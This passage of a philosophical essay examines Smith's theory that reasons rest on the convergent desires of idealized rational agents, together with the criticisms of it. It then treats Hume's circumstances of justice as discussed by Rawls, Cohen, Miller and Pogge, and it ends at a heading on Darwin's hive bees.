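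Sobel replies on behalf of a Humean, meaning someone who thinks that a person's reasons depend on what she would want after deliberating properly, and that different people may end up wanting different things. When two Humeans argue about whether the wine drinker has a reason to go to the bar, they are arguing about what she would want after proper deliberation, and either could be wrong, just as either could be wrong about how red wine affects her body. Sobel grants that a Humean may have no room for reasons that apply to all rational agents as such, but that would still leave the reasons that depend on what a particular person would want.

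Smith's other argument is that the desires a person starts with are arbitrary. If she had started with quite different ones, flawless deliberation might have led her to want the opposite of what she would in fact want. Smith thought that such an accidental fact could not justify anything. In a 1997 reply to critics, which Strandberg quotes, he wrote that "arbitrariness, as such, always undermines normativity". Truth is a standard for beliefs that doesn't vary with the believer. Since desires are neither true nor false, Smith hoped that agreement among all rational agents could provide a similar standard for them, without any appeal to mysterious non-natural properties.

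Sobel considers two readings of Smith's claim. If Smith means that people can't take their own desires seriously once they see them as arbitrary, sincere Humeans show that he is wrong. If he means that arbitrary desires don't justify anything, he is assuming what he has to prove, because Humeans hold that such desires are what give people reasons. Sobel could be perfectly rational without preferring chocolate ice cream to vanilla, and he sees nothing confused in thinking that his preference gives him a reason to choose chocolate.

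Twenty years later, in a footnote to *The Case for Stance-Dependent Reasons* (2019), Sobel added another objection. He observes that if all rational agents agree that someone who likes chocolate has a reason to choose it, they agree that an arbitrary liking can be a source of reasons. Smith's treatment of taste therefore conflicts with his complaint about arbitrariness.

Smith has an answer to this, though. Lonnie's dehydration was also an accident, and nobody thinks that undermines his reason to drink. On Smith's view, the liking for chocolate could play the same role. The basic reason would come from a desire that all rational agents share, roughly that people get what they like in such matters, and the liking would only determine what that reason requires of a particular person.

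The trouble with this answer is that it makes a very ordinary reason depend on something as remote as agreement among fully rational agents. Sobel reads Smith as holding that if such agents did not converge, nobody would have any reasons at all, including a reason to avoid pain or to choose an ice cream he likes over one that disgusts him. He suggests a weaker version, which matches the formula above, where each reason needs agreement only about itself. A dispute about taxation would then not abolish the reason to avoid pain. But Sobel rejects the weaker version too. He likes chocolate better, and he thinks that is enough to give him a reason to choose it, whatever other rational beings would want.

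### Writing in no desires, or all of them

Suppose first that C cannot include desires, only things like the bar, its wine list, a pub across the road and the money in a customer's pocket. A wine drinker and a beer drinker can both know everything about the two drinks, have perfectly coherent desires, and still want different things in C. The convergence claim then implies that neither has a reason to order her favourite. Since Smith agrees that tastes like these would survive full rationality, he can't leave them out of C altogether.

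He could try describing people's desires more loosely, so that both customers want something nice to drink. Sobel calls this thin convergence, and contrasts the wish to listen to music with the wish to play the Rolling Stones album *Exile on Main Street* very loud. Some thin convergence probably always exists, since perhaps every rational agent wants to live a good life or to avoid mistakes. But a theorist who switches to a vaguer description whenever people disagree can never be wrong, and convergence that thin would not be agreement about morality.

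Suppose that C may contain every desire. Let C* be the combination of a person's surroundings and her whole starting psychology. Any two people in C* have the same desires and the same surroundings, so idealizing them by the same procedure should give the same result, and people in the same circumstances will therefore have the same reasons. But this holds whatever people want, so Bernard Williams, whose relativism Smith was opposing, could accept it. On this way of talking, Owen Wingrave and a brother who longed to be a soldier would have different reasons only because their circumstances differed.

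Hubin (1999), in *Converging on values*, imagines someone who desires the suffering and death of other people for its own sake. If we treat this desire as Smith treats the liking for wine, we get the claim that anyone who wants others to suffer has a reason to make them suffer. A kind person could accept this claim and add that it doesn't apply to her. The two of them would then agree about reasons in the same sense as the two drinkers, but their agreement would do nothing to support morality.

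However, putting a desire into C doesn't guarantee agreement about what to do in C. Sobel illustrates this with a remark by Allan Gibbard, who dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it in a situation where he likes it. Gibbard is also against cruelty, and he wants himself not to be cruel even in a situation where he would want to be. He calls the first attitude a taste and the second an ideal. So a person who imagines having a strong desire to torment others, with that desire fully described in C*, can still want herself not to act on it there, while the cruel man may want the opposite for the same situation.

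Sobel concludes that full agreement could come about in two ways. In the first, all rational agents would treat every preference as a taste and want themselves, in any situation, to satisfy whatever preferences they have in it. A Humean could accept that, so Smith, who calls his theory anti-Humean, can't have meant it. In the second, rational agents would have to agree about which preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and also share the same ideals.

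The word "circumstance" covers both the squash player's urge to hit his opponent, which his advisor wants him not to act on, and the wine drinker's preference, which her advisor wants her to satisfy. Smith allowed for both cases when he wrote that whether and how a person should take her own preferences into account depends on what fully rational agents would agree in wanting. Almost any desire can therefore be a circumstance in the sense of a fact that the advisor knows about, but it is much harder to say which desires the advisor should want the person to satisfy.

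### Looking for a line between taste and value

A principled line would have to separate the liking for wine from the desire for others' suffering. Tubert's distinction between motivated and unmotivated desires doesn't do this, because Hubin's cruel man wants suffering for its own sake. His desire is as unmotivated as a taste for Russian novels, so Tubert's advisor would have to hold both fixed.

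Gibbard's test does better because it depends on whether someone wants a preference satisfied even in situations where she doesn't have it. Most people who like wine would be content to drink beer if they came to like beer better, while most people who oppose cruelty would not be content to be cruel if they came to enjoy it. But the test only sorts preferences by how the people who hold them regard them, and people can regard the same preference differently. Sobel notes that some people want to dress fashionably even in a situation where they no longer care about fashion, while others treat fashion as a matter of taste. Similarly, the cruel man might regard his cruelty as a taste to indulge while it lasts, or as an ideal he would be ashamed to abandon. We can use Gibbard's test to determine how he regards it, but not whether he is making a mistake.

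Nonmoral ideals, such as those about fashion, also create a difficulty for Smith. Gibbard describes "existential" ideals, which are choices about what kind of person to be that the chooser does not believe rationality requires of anyone. Someone may hold herself to a standard of elegance without thinking her scruffy friends irrational. If two rational people could hold different ideals of this sort, they would want different things for themselves in the same situation, so their desires would not converge. Sobel infers that Smith must make the strong claim that becoming fully rational would either eliminate all such ideals or show that rationality required them after all.

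In his 2019 paper, Sobel suggests another way to mark off matters of taste. Perhaps a choice is a matter of taste when reasons that don't depend on anyone's attitudes don't settle it. A choice between two whiskies or two colours of paint is often like this, since which is better for a person depends only on which she likes. Sobel uses the same idea to explain why arbitrariness seems damaging in some cases and not in others. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. If God's liking for an act were enough to make it right, then God could make torture right, and we feel sure that he could not. But a guest's liking for salted caramel ice cream does seem to give his host a reason to buy it, even if the liking is arbitrary.

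This is a convincing account of why we treat wine and cruelty differently, but it assumes that there are reasons against cruelty that hold whatever anyone wants. Smith can't start from that assumption, because he set out to explain those reasons by what rational agents would agree in wanting. He can only use that same agreement to distinguish tastes from other preferences, so a taste is a preference that all rational agents would want its owner to satisfy. This isn't circular as long as we have independent grounds for believing that rational agents, including those who start out cruel, would agree about cruelty.

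### Whether rational agents would agree

Smith's grounds in 1994 were mostly historical. People who argue about morality tend to reach agreement, and he thought the best explanation was that they were converging on "extremely unobvious a priori moral truths". He added that people already agree about a great deal, as their shared use of words like "courage" and "brutality" shows. Disputes that once looked hopeless have ended, partly through argument, and some of the remaining disputes come from a failure to think rationally.

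Sobel answers that much past agreement had causes other than facts and good logic. People argued from false beliefs or bad logic, or with opponents who were in no position to object. They shared an education and a moral vocabulary with those they persuaded, or they were persuasive for reasons unrelated to the quality of their arguments. A shared vocabulary is especially poor evidence, because people who use "brutality" in the same way agree about a good deal before the argument begins. Smith would need a series of cases in which radically different cultures came to agree because of facts and logic. Sobel also notices that Smith's optimism is in tension with his sympathy for Derek Parfit's view that non-religious ethics is very young and that we can't yet tell whether it will lead to agreement. If Parfit is right, centuries of agreement that rested on religious authority can't show what people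 would agree on without it.

Hubin's paper appeared in the same journal a few months later and concentrates on the process of idealization. Hubin first argues that Smith can't simply declare it irrational not to want suffering to diminish, which would make it trivially true that all rational agents want that. Nor can Smith define correct deliberation as whatever leads to the correct desires. The procedure has to make its result correct, as a fair lottery makes whatever result it produces fair. It also has to produce agreement from every conceivable starting point, because otherwise the agreement might be due to an accident of human nature.

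Hubin then says that information could achieve more than some Humeans think. If he learned that his love of dangerous sports frightened his family, he might try to get rid of that love, even though he loved the sports for their own sake. But the information would have this effect only because he also wants to avoid frightening his family. Nothing guarantees that the cruel man has a desire that would lead him, given new information, to try to get rid of his cruelty.

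The argument then depends mostly on coherence, and Hubin doubts that coherence always improves a set of desires. Suppose he wants to eat strawberries, raspberries and oranges but not blackberries or tangerines. He could make his desires more systematic by coming to like all berries and dislike all citrus fruit, but it is hard to see what mistake he would have corrected. Coherence looks more promising when two people care only about their friends. They might look for a relevant difference between friends and strangers, find none they are willing to defend, and end up caring about everyone. But they start with some concern for others. Hubin sees no reason to expect that someone who loves other people's flourishing and someone who loves their suffering would ever come to want the same things, however long they deliberated, since each could have a general and unified set of desires.

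Reflection might even make people disagree more. Hubin imagines two people who differ slightly over how steeply income tax should rise with income. As they learn more and make their views more systematic, one becomes a radical egalitarian and the other an advocate of *laissez-faire*, so they disagree about tax far more than before.

Finally, Hubin argues that the process may not have a single result even for one person. He calls one set of desires an admissible successor of another if an agent could get from the second to the first by removing false beliefs, adding relevant true ones and deliberating without rational error. Several general principles can fit the same particular desires, just as several theories can fit the same observations, so some sets of desires probably have more than one admissible successor. If so, f(P, I, C) does not always have a unique value, and two people with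 identical desires in identical circumstances could both deliberate faultlessly and end up wanting different things. This is a problem for Humeans as well as for Smith, because there may then be no fact about what a person's idealized self would want until we specify the path she takes.

David Enoch gives a further reason to doubt that convergence would simply happen. *Moral Objectivity, Convergence, and Desires* (Dalsotto 2018) discusses his thought experiment, in which people each pick a number between 0 and 1 and all pick the same one. If they were human, something about human brains might explain it, perhaps an attraction to 0.5. If they included every possible person, many with quite different brains, we could not believe the result without some other explanation. Smith therefore needed to explain what would make rational agents converge. The thought experiment does not show that they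 would fail to, since desires, unlike the numbers, are subject to argument.

Hubin thinks that if idealized agents would not converge in their desires, we should give up the demand for convergence rather than conclude that nobody has any reasons. He finds that conclusion too much to accept when we could instead hold that reasons are relative to people's desires.

### Two parents and one life preserver

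Howard raises a problem that would remain even if idealized agents had similar values. He accepts that many differences in reasons are merely derived. Ronnie has a reason to go to a party because he loves dancing, and Bradley, who hates dancing, lacks that reason. A guest who has promised to come also has a reason that other people lack. It might seem that all differences between people's reasons could go into C in the same way.

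Smith's own discussion suggests otherwise. He describes a man on a beach who can save either two strangers on his left or his own child on his right, and who swims to the right because the child is his. Smith distinguishes a reason to save people in general from the reason the father would express by saying "that's my child". Howard calls the father's reason genuinely *de se* and explains why only the father has it. A consideration can be a reason for someone only if he can act on it, and to act on it he must be able to think the corresponding thought. Other people can think that the child is the father's, but that is a different thought from the father's first-person one, which only he can think.

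Suppose that two children are drowning, each with a parent on the shore, and there is only one life preserver. Smith held that what we have reason to do is what it is desirable that we do, and that desirability is not relative to anyone. If each parent has a special reason to save their own child, it seems to follow that saving the first child is both more and less desirable than saving the second. The natural way to avoid this contradiction is to call the two rescues equally desirable, as a bystander might, but then neither parent has a special reason to save their own child.

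Sobel's account of convergence makes Howard's problem look less serious, because each parent wants to save his or her own child, and these desires have the same *de se* content. Howard considers this agreement shallow, like that of two runners who both want to win, because different events would satisfy each desire. Whether Sobel or Howard is right depends on what Smith needs convergence for. If he needs only the general rule that parents should save their own children, the parents agree enough. But if their agreement must also determine which outcome is desirable for everyone, as his remarks on desirability suggest, Howard's problem remains.

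Smith later let value be relative to the person judging, so that each outcome could be better relative to one parent. Howard objects that a reason only one person has to prefer an outcome does not show that the outcome is better. He compares it to the reason a demon creates by threatening to harm someone unless she prefers one of two identical saucers of mud. The threat may give her a reason to prefer that saucer, but not to sip from it, since sipping wouldn't prevent the harm. The comparison seems strained, because a mother's love for her child is a reason to rescue the child and not only to prefer that someone does. Howard says his argument needs more defence.

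Howard himself proposes that aims can be better or worse depending on how the person who has them thinks of them. Imagine a mother who sees her child drowning and, because of a trick of the light on the waves, seems to see a stranger's child drowning too. There is only one child, so the same rescue would achieve both her aim of saving "my child" and her aim of saving "that stranger's child", but Howard thinks the first aim is more worthy of desire. It is worthy without qualification, and every rational agent could agree that it is. Since only the mother can adopt it, only she has the special duty that goes with it.

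This proposal reconciles the parents' conflicting duties with a shared standard of value. But if a stranger accepts that the mother's aim is especially good, one might wonder why the stranger shouldn't do more to help her achieve it than to help an equally needy child with no parent present. The proposal also doesn't help with cruelty, because "that my enemy suffers" is a first-person aim too, and we would still need a way to tell that it is unworthy.

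### Smith's dead end

By 2024 Smith had come to think that the route he took in *The Moral Problem* "leads to a dead end". He still believed that moral facts give everyone reasons, whatever they happen to want, and that reasons depend on idealized desires, but he gave up his original argument that idealized agents would converge.

That argument relied on a link between desires and beliefs about what is desirable. Someone who believes an outcome is desirable but doesn't desire it has a less coherent mind than someone who believes this and does desire it. So if moral argument led people to agree about what is desirable, and they became more coherent, their desires would converge too. Smith expected this to happen as religious thinking declined and people reasoned better.

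Smith now accepts an objection from Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath. People who argue about ethics usually try to bring their general principles and particular judgments into balance, and the result can be no better than the judgments they start with. Smith illustrates this with two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names recall Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Both are excellent reasoners, and each examines the other's premises and finds grounds to reject them. Shinger becomes a utilitarian, while Shcanlon arrives at a theory based on principles that people could justify to one another. If ideal reasoners agree, at most one of the two can be ideal, but we can't tell which without knowing whose premises were credible. Smith can't define credible premises as those that lead to knowledge of what is desirable, because on his theory what is desirable depends on what ideal reasoners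 would all want. In 1994 he blamed bad premises on group-think or intellectual arrogance, but he now admits that he had no way to identify either without first assuming where ideal reasoners would end up.

Smith has replaced this argument with one from the nature of agency. He believes it shows that ideal agents would converge only on a desire to help everyone have the capacities of an agent and a desire not to interfere with their use. Beyond that, he accepts that ideal agents may want to live in very different ways, and he says he was wrong to insist that non-moral reasons must not be arbitrary. We are free to choose how to live partly because our other desires are arbitrary.

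This comes close to what Sobel and Hubin had argued about taste. The wine drinker can have a reason to visit the bar because she likes wine, even if full rationality would never have led anyone else to like it. Smith describes what is desirable as relative to an agent at a time, though the relativity matters less for the desires that all ideal agents share. Cruelty now differs from taste, because tormenting others interferes with them, and every ideal agent would want not to interfere. But Smith also says that we must weigh the reasons to help and not to interfere against the reason to do what we want, and that his argument leaves their weights vague. So the cruel man's desire may still give him some small reason to act on it, even if stronger reasons always outweigh it.

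Smith's 2024 position also makes it less clear whether a wine drinker and a beer drinker differ in their basic reasons. In 1994 he thought that non-moral value would turn out to rest on variations of one shared desire, the desire to satisfy whatever desires one happens to have. On that view, the two drinkers would differ only in their derived reasons. In 2024 he still writes that we all have a reason to do whatever we want, within moral limits, which fits his earlier view. But he also says that non-moral reasons are grounded in particular desires that an ideal agent could lack. If the wine drinker's idealized self wants wine for its own sake, and not as one way of getting what she wants, then her reason to drink it is basic, and the beer drinker doesn't share it.

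## Plenty, scarcity and shipwreck as tests of reasons of justice

The wine drinker's reasons depended on what she likes. A reason not to take a neighbour's grain seems less personal, but David Hume thought that it also depends on conditions that could have been different, such as how much grain there is and whether anyone else respects property. In *Of Justice*, the third section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he changes these conditions one at a time and asks whether people would still have any use for justice, by which he means mainly the rules of property and promising. He holds that these rules owe their origin and all their merit to their public usefulness.

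### Hume's cases

Hume first supposes that nature gives everyone whatever they could want. The weather is so mild that nobody needs clothes, wild plants taste delicious, and people spend their days on music, poetry and conversation. He thinks the other virtues would flourish there, but nobody would have thought of justice. If someone took the fruit I was about to eat, I could pick another just as good. We already treat air this way, and Hume remarks that a country with plenty of land and very little water might have property in water but not in land.

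Hume then imagines that human needs stay the same but everyone cares as much about other people as about themselves. Nobody would ask for a promise of help, because others would already want to help, and boundary stones between fields would serve no purpose. Families come close to this. Religious enthusiasts have tried to hold all their goods in common, but Hume says they went back to private property once their selfishness returned.

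Hume also considers the opposite extreme, a society so short of necessities that no thrift or work could save most of its members. He thinks the strict laws of justice then give way to self-preservation. After a shipwreck, a survivor may seize anything that will keep him alive, whoever owned it before. People starving in a besieged city need not die out of respect for property. Even in milder shortages, governments open granaries without the owners' consent. Hume doubts that anyone would call it a crime if people under no government divided bread equally by force during a famine.

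Hume also imagines a virtuous man among ruffians who care nothing for fairness and are too short-sighted to see that they are destroying themselves. He says the man must arm himself with any sword or shield he can find, no matter whose it is, and think only of his own safety. Similarly, the laws of war replace the ordinary rules because they suit the new situation, and a nation whose enemy ignores those laws must stop observing them too.

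Hume also imagines a change in the species itself. He argues that if human beings could each survive and reproduce alone, and never dealt with one another, they would be as incapable of justice as of conversation.

He concludes that if we make justice useless, we "totally destroy its essence" and end people's obligation to observe it. Ordinary human life lies between the extremes. We favour ourselves and our friends but can learn the advantages of fairness, and we get little from nature without work but a great deal with it.

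### Rawls's circumstances of justice

John Rawls turned these cases into background conditions he called the circumstances of justice. According to Seven Pillars Institute's *Justice, Circumstances of*, these are the usual conditions in which people can and need to cooperate. The objective circumstances include a shared territory, roughly comparable strength and moderate scarcity of resources. The subjective circumstances are people's conflicting aims and values. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* illustrates the upper limit of moderate scarcity with fresh air and clean water, which raised no questions of fair distribution before the industrial revolution.

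Rawls changed Hume's case of universal kindness, because he thought that saints and heroes could clash over their ideals as bitterly as selfish people clash over goods. Disputes about justice would disappear only among saints who all shared one ideal. Two people devoted to each other's good might still quarrel over a field if one thought they both needed a school there and the other thought they needed a shrine.

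People in Rawls's original position choose principles without knowing their own talents, their place in society or how rich their society is. They do know the general facts of psychology and economics. They also know that their society is in the circumstances of justice, so they never have to choose principles for Hume's extremes. Rawls says that first principles always hold, but he qualifies this in brackets with "under the circumstances of justice".

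*The circumstances of justice* argues that these conditions, which most political philosophers take from Hume, are neither necessary nor sufficient for justice. They can all hold in a prisoner's dilemma, where each party does better by cheating whatever the other does, yet there is no justice between the parties. Hume's ruffians seem to be in much the same position. He doesn't say that they are short of anything, and the virtuous man among them is in trouble because nobody around him will keep a rule.

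### What an idealized agent would want in each setting

Suppose a person's idealized self is fully informed and wants people to live and do well as an end in itself. In the land of plenty, the idealized self would want the actual person to take whatever she likes and let others do the same. In ordinary scarcity, it would want her to respect fences and keep promises, because otherwise few people would bother to sow crops or rely on one another. In the shipwreck, it would want her to grab a floating plank without asking who owns it, and among the ruffians, to pick up the sword. One desire explains all of this advice, so her basic reason stays the same and only her derived reasons change.

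A different idealized self might want people to respect property for its own sake, but only where goods are scarce and there is still enough for most people to live on. Because this desire doesn't depend on any further desire, it gives the person a basic reason to respect property in ordinary conditions, and that reason disappears in the land of plenty and in the shipwreck. Both idealized selves could give the same advice in all of Hume's settings, so the advice alone can't show whether a basic reason has disappeared.

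Hume's explanation favours a single basic reason, because he appeals to usefulness in almost every case. In *Justice and Property*, an extract from his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, he says that generosity and abundance would destroy the idea of justice only because they would make it useless. He also argues that if a change in people's temper and circumstances would "entirely alter our duties and obligations", our sense of justice can't come from discovering eternal relations that bind everyone. That doesn't follow if the duties that change are all derived from a more basic one. If Lonnie recovered, he would lose his reason to drink clear fluids but still have a reason to look after his health.

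Extreme scarcity is a harder case for Hume than he suggests, because his own example of what people may do in a famine is to divide the bread equally. Suppose there is enough bread to keep a hundred people alive, but ten of them own half. An idealized self who cares about everyone would want them to share it. If there is only enough for forty, equal shares would kill everyone, and she might want them to draw lots. Anyone who rigged the draw would seem to wrong the losers. So the rules of property may lapse in a famine while some reason to treat people fairly remains.

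Property might also keep some weight in an emergency. If a survivor burns another passenger's boat to keep warm, many people would think that he did right but still owes her something for it. That makes more sense if her ownership gave him a reason that his need outweighed than if the reason had disappeared. However, someone who thinks this reason was only ever derived from other reasons could say that paying her back would do some good.

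Hume also imagines a rational creature, unacquainted with human nature, that tries to work out which rules of property would best serve mankind. It first thinks of giving the most to the most virtuous. Hume grants that this might work under an infinitely intelligent ruler. But human merit is hard to see, and people think too well of themselves to agree about it, so the rule would break up society. He rejects equal shares on similar grounds, even though he admits that a luxury often takes far more satisfaction from the poor than it gives the rich. People differ in skill and effort, so shares would soon become unequal again, and keeping them equal would take constant and oppressive supervision. In terms of the function W = f(P, I, C), the creature has the right aim in P but lacks information that the term I should have supplied. The same aim could support its rule in a species whose members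 could immediately see one another's merit.

### Cohen's argument from facts to principles

G. A. Cohen's article "Facts and Principles" (2003), which he later expanded into a chapter of *Rescuing Justice and Equality*, offers a general argument that reasons like these go back to something that doesn't vary. Mandle (2009), in *Cohen on Rescuing Justice from the Facts (ch.6)*, sets out the definitions and premises. A principle is a general directive about what people ought or ought not to do. A fact is any truth, other than a principle, that someone might reasonably think supports a principle. The argument goes as follows:

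1. If a fact F supports a principle P, there is an explanation of why it does.
2. The explanation invokes or implies a more ultimate principle, P₁, which someone who holds P would still accept even if she denied F.
3. If P₁ rests on another fact, F₁, steps 1 and 2 apply again and lead to a principle P₂, and so on.
4. The series cannot go on forever.
5. It therefore ends in a principle that rests on no fact.

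Cohen considers step 1 self-evident, and he defends step 2 by challenging opponents to produce a counterexample. He gives several reasons for step 4, including that few people will believe there are infinitely many principles. He also says that someone who needed an endless series would not clearly grasp why she holds the principles she does. His thesis applies only to people who do grasp this, whether or not their principles are correct.

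His example is promise-keeping. P is the principle that we should keep our promises, and F is the fact that people can pursue their projects successfully only if others keep promises made to them. F supports P because of a further principle, P₁, that we should help people to pursue their projects. If we came to believe that broken promises never disrupted anyone's projects, we would lose this ground for P but could still accept P₁. Someone might accept P₁ only because pursuing projects makes people happy (F₁). Her reason would then depend on P₂, that we should make people happy. If she would hold P₂ whatever the facts were, the series of principles would end there.

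We can treat Hume's rules of property in the same way. F is the fact that people will suffer without rules about who owns what, because goods are scarce and easy to carry off and people's kindness is limited. The principle that we should prevent suffering explains why F supports having such rules. If Cohen is right, F is false in the land of plenty, but the principle still holds.

Cohen's argument also creates a problem for idealized-desire theories. Suppose someone supports a fundamental principle by saying that we would have a certain disposition under idealized conditions. Mandle points out that this is also a fact by Cohen's definition, so a further principle must explain why it matters, and the original one wasn't fundamental. The obvious candidate for the further principle is that everyone should do what her idealized self would want. A theorist can resist this step, as with Schroeder's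 skier, by treating the idealized desire as what having a reason consists in. Cohen might not be satisfied, because he thinks that any ground needs an explanation of why it is a ground.

Other critics have attacked step 4. Ypi (2012) compares Cohen's series with the Third Man argument, an ancient objection to Plato's theory of Forms. If large things are large because of a Form of Largeness, and that Form is itself large, we seem to need another Form to explain what the first Form and the large things have in common, and so on without end. Ypi thinks a similar regress undermines Cohen's claim that the search for reasons comes to an end. Cohen can offer some reply, since he allows that an ultimate principle might be self-evident or need no grounds.

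Mandle's main complaint is that Cohen's view of justification is too narrow. We often support general principles by their fit with particular judgments, and our most secure judgments concern human beings in familiar conditions. In a comment on Mandle's post, the philosopher Tom Hurka answers that Cohen is talking about what explains a principle, not how we discover it. Gravity explains why a ball falls, but we learn about gravity by watching balls fall. Similarly, judgments about shipwrecks and promises could be evidence for a principle that would hold even if there were no ships. This reply seems to answer Mandle's complaint, though it doesn't show that step 2 is true.

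### Rawls, Miller and Pogge

Rawls wrote that the fundamental principles of justice properly depend on natural facts about people in society. He relied, for instance, on the facts that talented people may need incentives to use their talents productively and that people will go on disagreeing about what matters most in life. Cohen accuses him of confusing first principles of justice with rules of regulation, which a society adopts for their effects. Judging those effects requires principles that the rules themselves can't provide.

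In *Cohen and Rawlsian Constructivism*, Mandle (2003) replies that Rawls doesn't hold the view Cohen attacks. Mandle describes Cohen's real target as constructivism, which treats principles of justice as the outcome of a suitable procedure of choice. The choosers in the original position use facts about human beings, but Cohen can still ask why a choice under those conditions should bind anyone. He expects the answer to contain a principle the choosers did not choose.

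In *Political philosophy for Earthlings*, Miller (2013) responds directly to Cohen's challenge. He argues that a fact can support a principle because the principle presupposes it, without combining with another principle to entail it. For example, Radcliffe must be a woman to be entitled to enter the women's marathon, though there may be other conditions too. Miller thinks that the principle of liberty similarly presupposes that human beings can make self-conscious choices about how to live. A cow can't imagine being in a different field, so giving her no choice of fields doesn't deprive her of anything that matters morally.

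Cohen could answer by appealing to a more ultimate principle, that any creature capable of self-conscious choice ought to have liberty. Miller objects that this only restates the connection and would not help anyone who found it puzzling. *How Insensitive*, another reply to Cohen, likewise says that turning "F supports P" into "if F, then P" is trivial and that the conditional explains nothing. For the same reason, Miller thinks we can see directly that rules of property would be senseless in Hume's land of plenty. He accepts that Hume may have had a principle about suffering or utility in mind, but denies that we need one to understand the case.

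Miller is right that people can see the connection without stating a further principle. But when he explains it, he says the cow is not deprived of anything that matters, which sounds a lot like an appeal to a principle against depriving creatures of what they can value. Similarly, if we say property would be pointless in the land of plenty, we can ask what its point is elsewhere. If the answer is that it keeps people fed and secure, that reason also exists in the land of plenty.

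In *Cohen to the Rescue!*, Pogge (2008) distinguishes two ways a principle can be sensitive to facts. It is internally fact-sensitive if its content refers to facts, and externally fact-sensitive if it applies only when certain facts obtain. "When goods are scarce, share them fairly" refers to scarcity but could apply everywhere, even where nothing is scarce and nobody has to do anything to comply. "Share goods fairly" could be a principle that applies only where goods are scarce. Pogge thinks Cohen would probably accept fundamental principles of the internal kind. Such principles would take facts into account without being grounded in them, like the ban on hurting people in Estlund's example.

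The advice model makes the internal kind easy to describe. Someone who lives amid plenty may have an idealized self who wants people to share fairly if the fruit ever runs out. She can want this whether or not it ever does, so with P and I fixed, a change in C alone can't remove the desire. It could disappear if growing up amid plenty had given the person a different starting psychology, without a concern for fair shares. Miller would add that a conditional desire doesn't explain why scarcity matters. The desire for people to live and do well is a better candidate for the basic reason because it does explain this.

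### A planet with other resources

If food grew on every bush of a planet but breathable air came from only a few vents, Hume would expect its inhabitants to have property in air but not in food, as in his example of a country with property in water but not in land. On Cohen's view, the ultimate principles are the same there as on Earth, and only the rules of regulation differ. Rawls's choosers would need to know the general facts about the inhabitants and the vents, and they might choose different first principles from the ones he recommends for us. If air were plentiful too, Rawls's choosers would not need to choose principles for dividing it.

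Miller compares Cohen's approach to that of a starship crew who settle the basic principles in space and then work out how to apply them on each planet they visit. He thinks the crew should first learn how the creatures on a planet live and only then look for principles that suit them. He regards this advice as a guide to finding political principles rather than a political principle itself. Pogge's distinction raises the question of whether a principle about scarce air would also be in force on Earth, where it would seldom require anything, or only on a planet where air is scarce.

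Human castaways who landed there would probably get the same advice from all of them, not to keep a vent to themselves. The disagreement would matter more if the inhabitants were very unlike us. Cohen himself is bewildered by the question of what principles we would affirm for beings who lived for only twenty-four hours but were otherwise like adult humans. A rule about saving for old age would mean little to them, and it is unclear how they should treat a promise to do something next week. Mandle shares Cohen's bewilderment and thinks we will learn more about justice by starting from beings like ourselves. That is sensible advice about method, but it leaves open whether a common principle covers both kinds of being.

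Miller also lets principles depend on facts about particular societies. He wants political philosophy to guide citizens, so it should not propose principles whose results they would find abhorrent even after reasoned discussion. Abolishing the family might make opportunities more equal, but people in liberal societies would find that intolerable, and Miller thinks this counts against principles that require it. Go (2023), in *Facts principles and global justice*, notes that Miller calls his approach "evidence-based political philosophy". This approach is more cautious than idealization because it treats citizens' deepest commitments as largely fixed, while a fully informed version of a citizen might give some of them up. Miller's limit seems reasonable as a guide to what a political movement should propose now, but less convincing as a limit on what justice could require, since people have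 also found it intolerable to give up unjust privileges.

### Creatures too weak to resist

One of Hume's cases varies power rather than resources. He imagines a species living among us that is rational but so much weaker in body and mind that its members could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thinks the laws of humanity would require us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice and they could have no property against us. They would have to hand over whatever we wanted, and only our kindness would restrain us.

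Hume says that animals are plainly in this situation, though he leaves open how far they can reason. He adds that Europeans were tempted by their superiority over the people he calls "barbarous Indians" to imagine that these people were in it too, and to abandon justice and even humanity toward them. His wording suggests that the Europeans were wrong. In many countries, he says, men are strong enough to keep women in something like slavery, but women can usually charm individual men into siding with them, and so share in the rights of society. On this account, women's rights depend on their influence over men, which is an alarmingly weak basis for a right.

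The appeal to usefulness also works differently for the weak creatures than for the land of plenty. Justice would be useless in the land of plenty because nobody there would gain from rules of property. But the weak creatures would gain a great deal from such rules, since they could store food without fear that we would take it. The rules would be useless only to us. Hume reaches his conclusion by leaving the creatures out of the public whose interests count, on the grounds that our dealings with them would not amount to a society.

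So it matters what the idealized agent wants for its own sake. If a human being's idealized self wants all creatures who can suffer or make plans to do well, she will want the actual human to leave the creatures' stores alone, at least when he doesn't need them to survive. If she wants only the benefits of cooperating with those who could otherwise harm her, she will see no reason for restraint beyond whatever kindness she feels. Either desire could explain why people should respect property in ordinary scarcity, when everyone is about equally strong, but Hume's conclusion about the weak creatures follows only from the second desire.

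Suppose the creatures invent a weapon that makes them as dangerous as we are. On Hume's view, they could then have rights against us, although their needs and their ability to reason would not have changed. Cohen's method is useful here because it requires us to state the principle that would explain why their weakness mattered. It would have to be something like "restrain yourself only towards those who can retaliate", and few people would accept that as a basic principle of justice.

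Rawls's position on the case is awkward because comparable strength is one of his objective circumstances of justice, so creatures this weak seem to fall outside his theory. Yet he denies that dividing things according to people's power to threaten one another is a conception of justice. He criticizes R. B. Braithwaite's proposal for two neighbours, a trumpeter and a pianist, who disturb each other when they play. The proposal gives the trumpeter twenty-six evenings to the pianist's seventeen because he minds the noise less and so has the stronger threat. If people in the original position had to consider that they might belong to the weaker species, they would surely want rules that protected it. They can ignore that possibility only because Rawls assumes that everyone has comparable strength.

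Miller could say that justice presupposes rough equality of power, as liberty presupposes self-conscious choice. But a creature's own capacity for choice helps explain why liberty is good for it. Although nobody fears the weak creatures, their food and safety are no less valuable to them. If they can make self-conscious choices, Miller's own account of liberty gives us grounds for leaving them free.

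Power does change what the creatures have reason to do. If a human demands a creature's harvest and will kill it for refusing, the creature's idealized self will want it to hand the harvest over, just as the squash player's idealized self plans around his temper. But the threat only gives the creature a reason to comply; it doesn't give the human any reason to make the demand.

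## Darwin's hive bees and the idealization of another species

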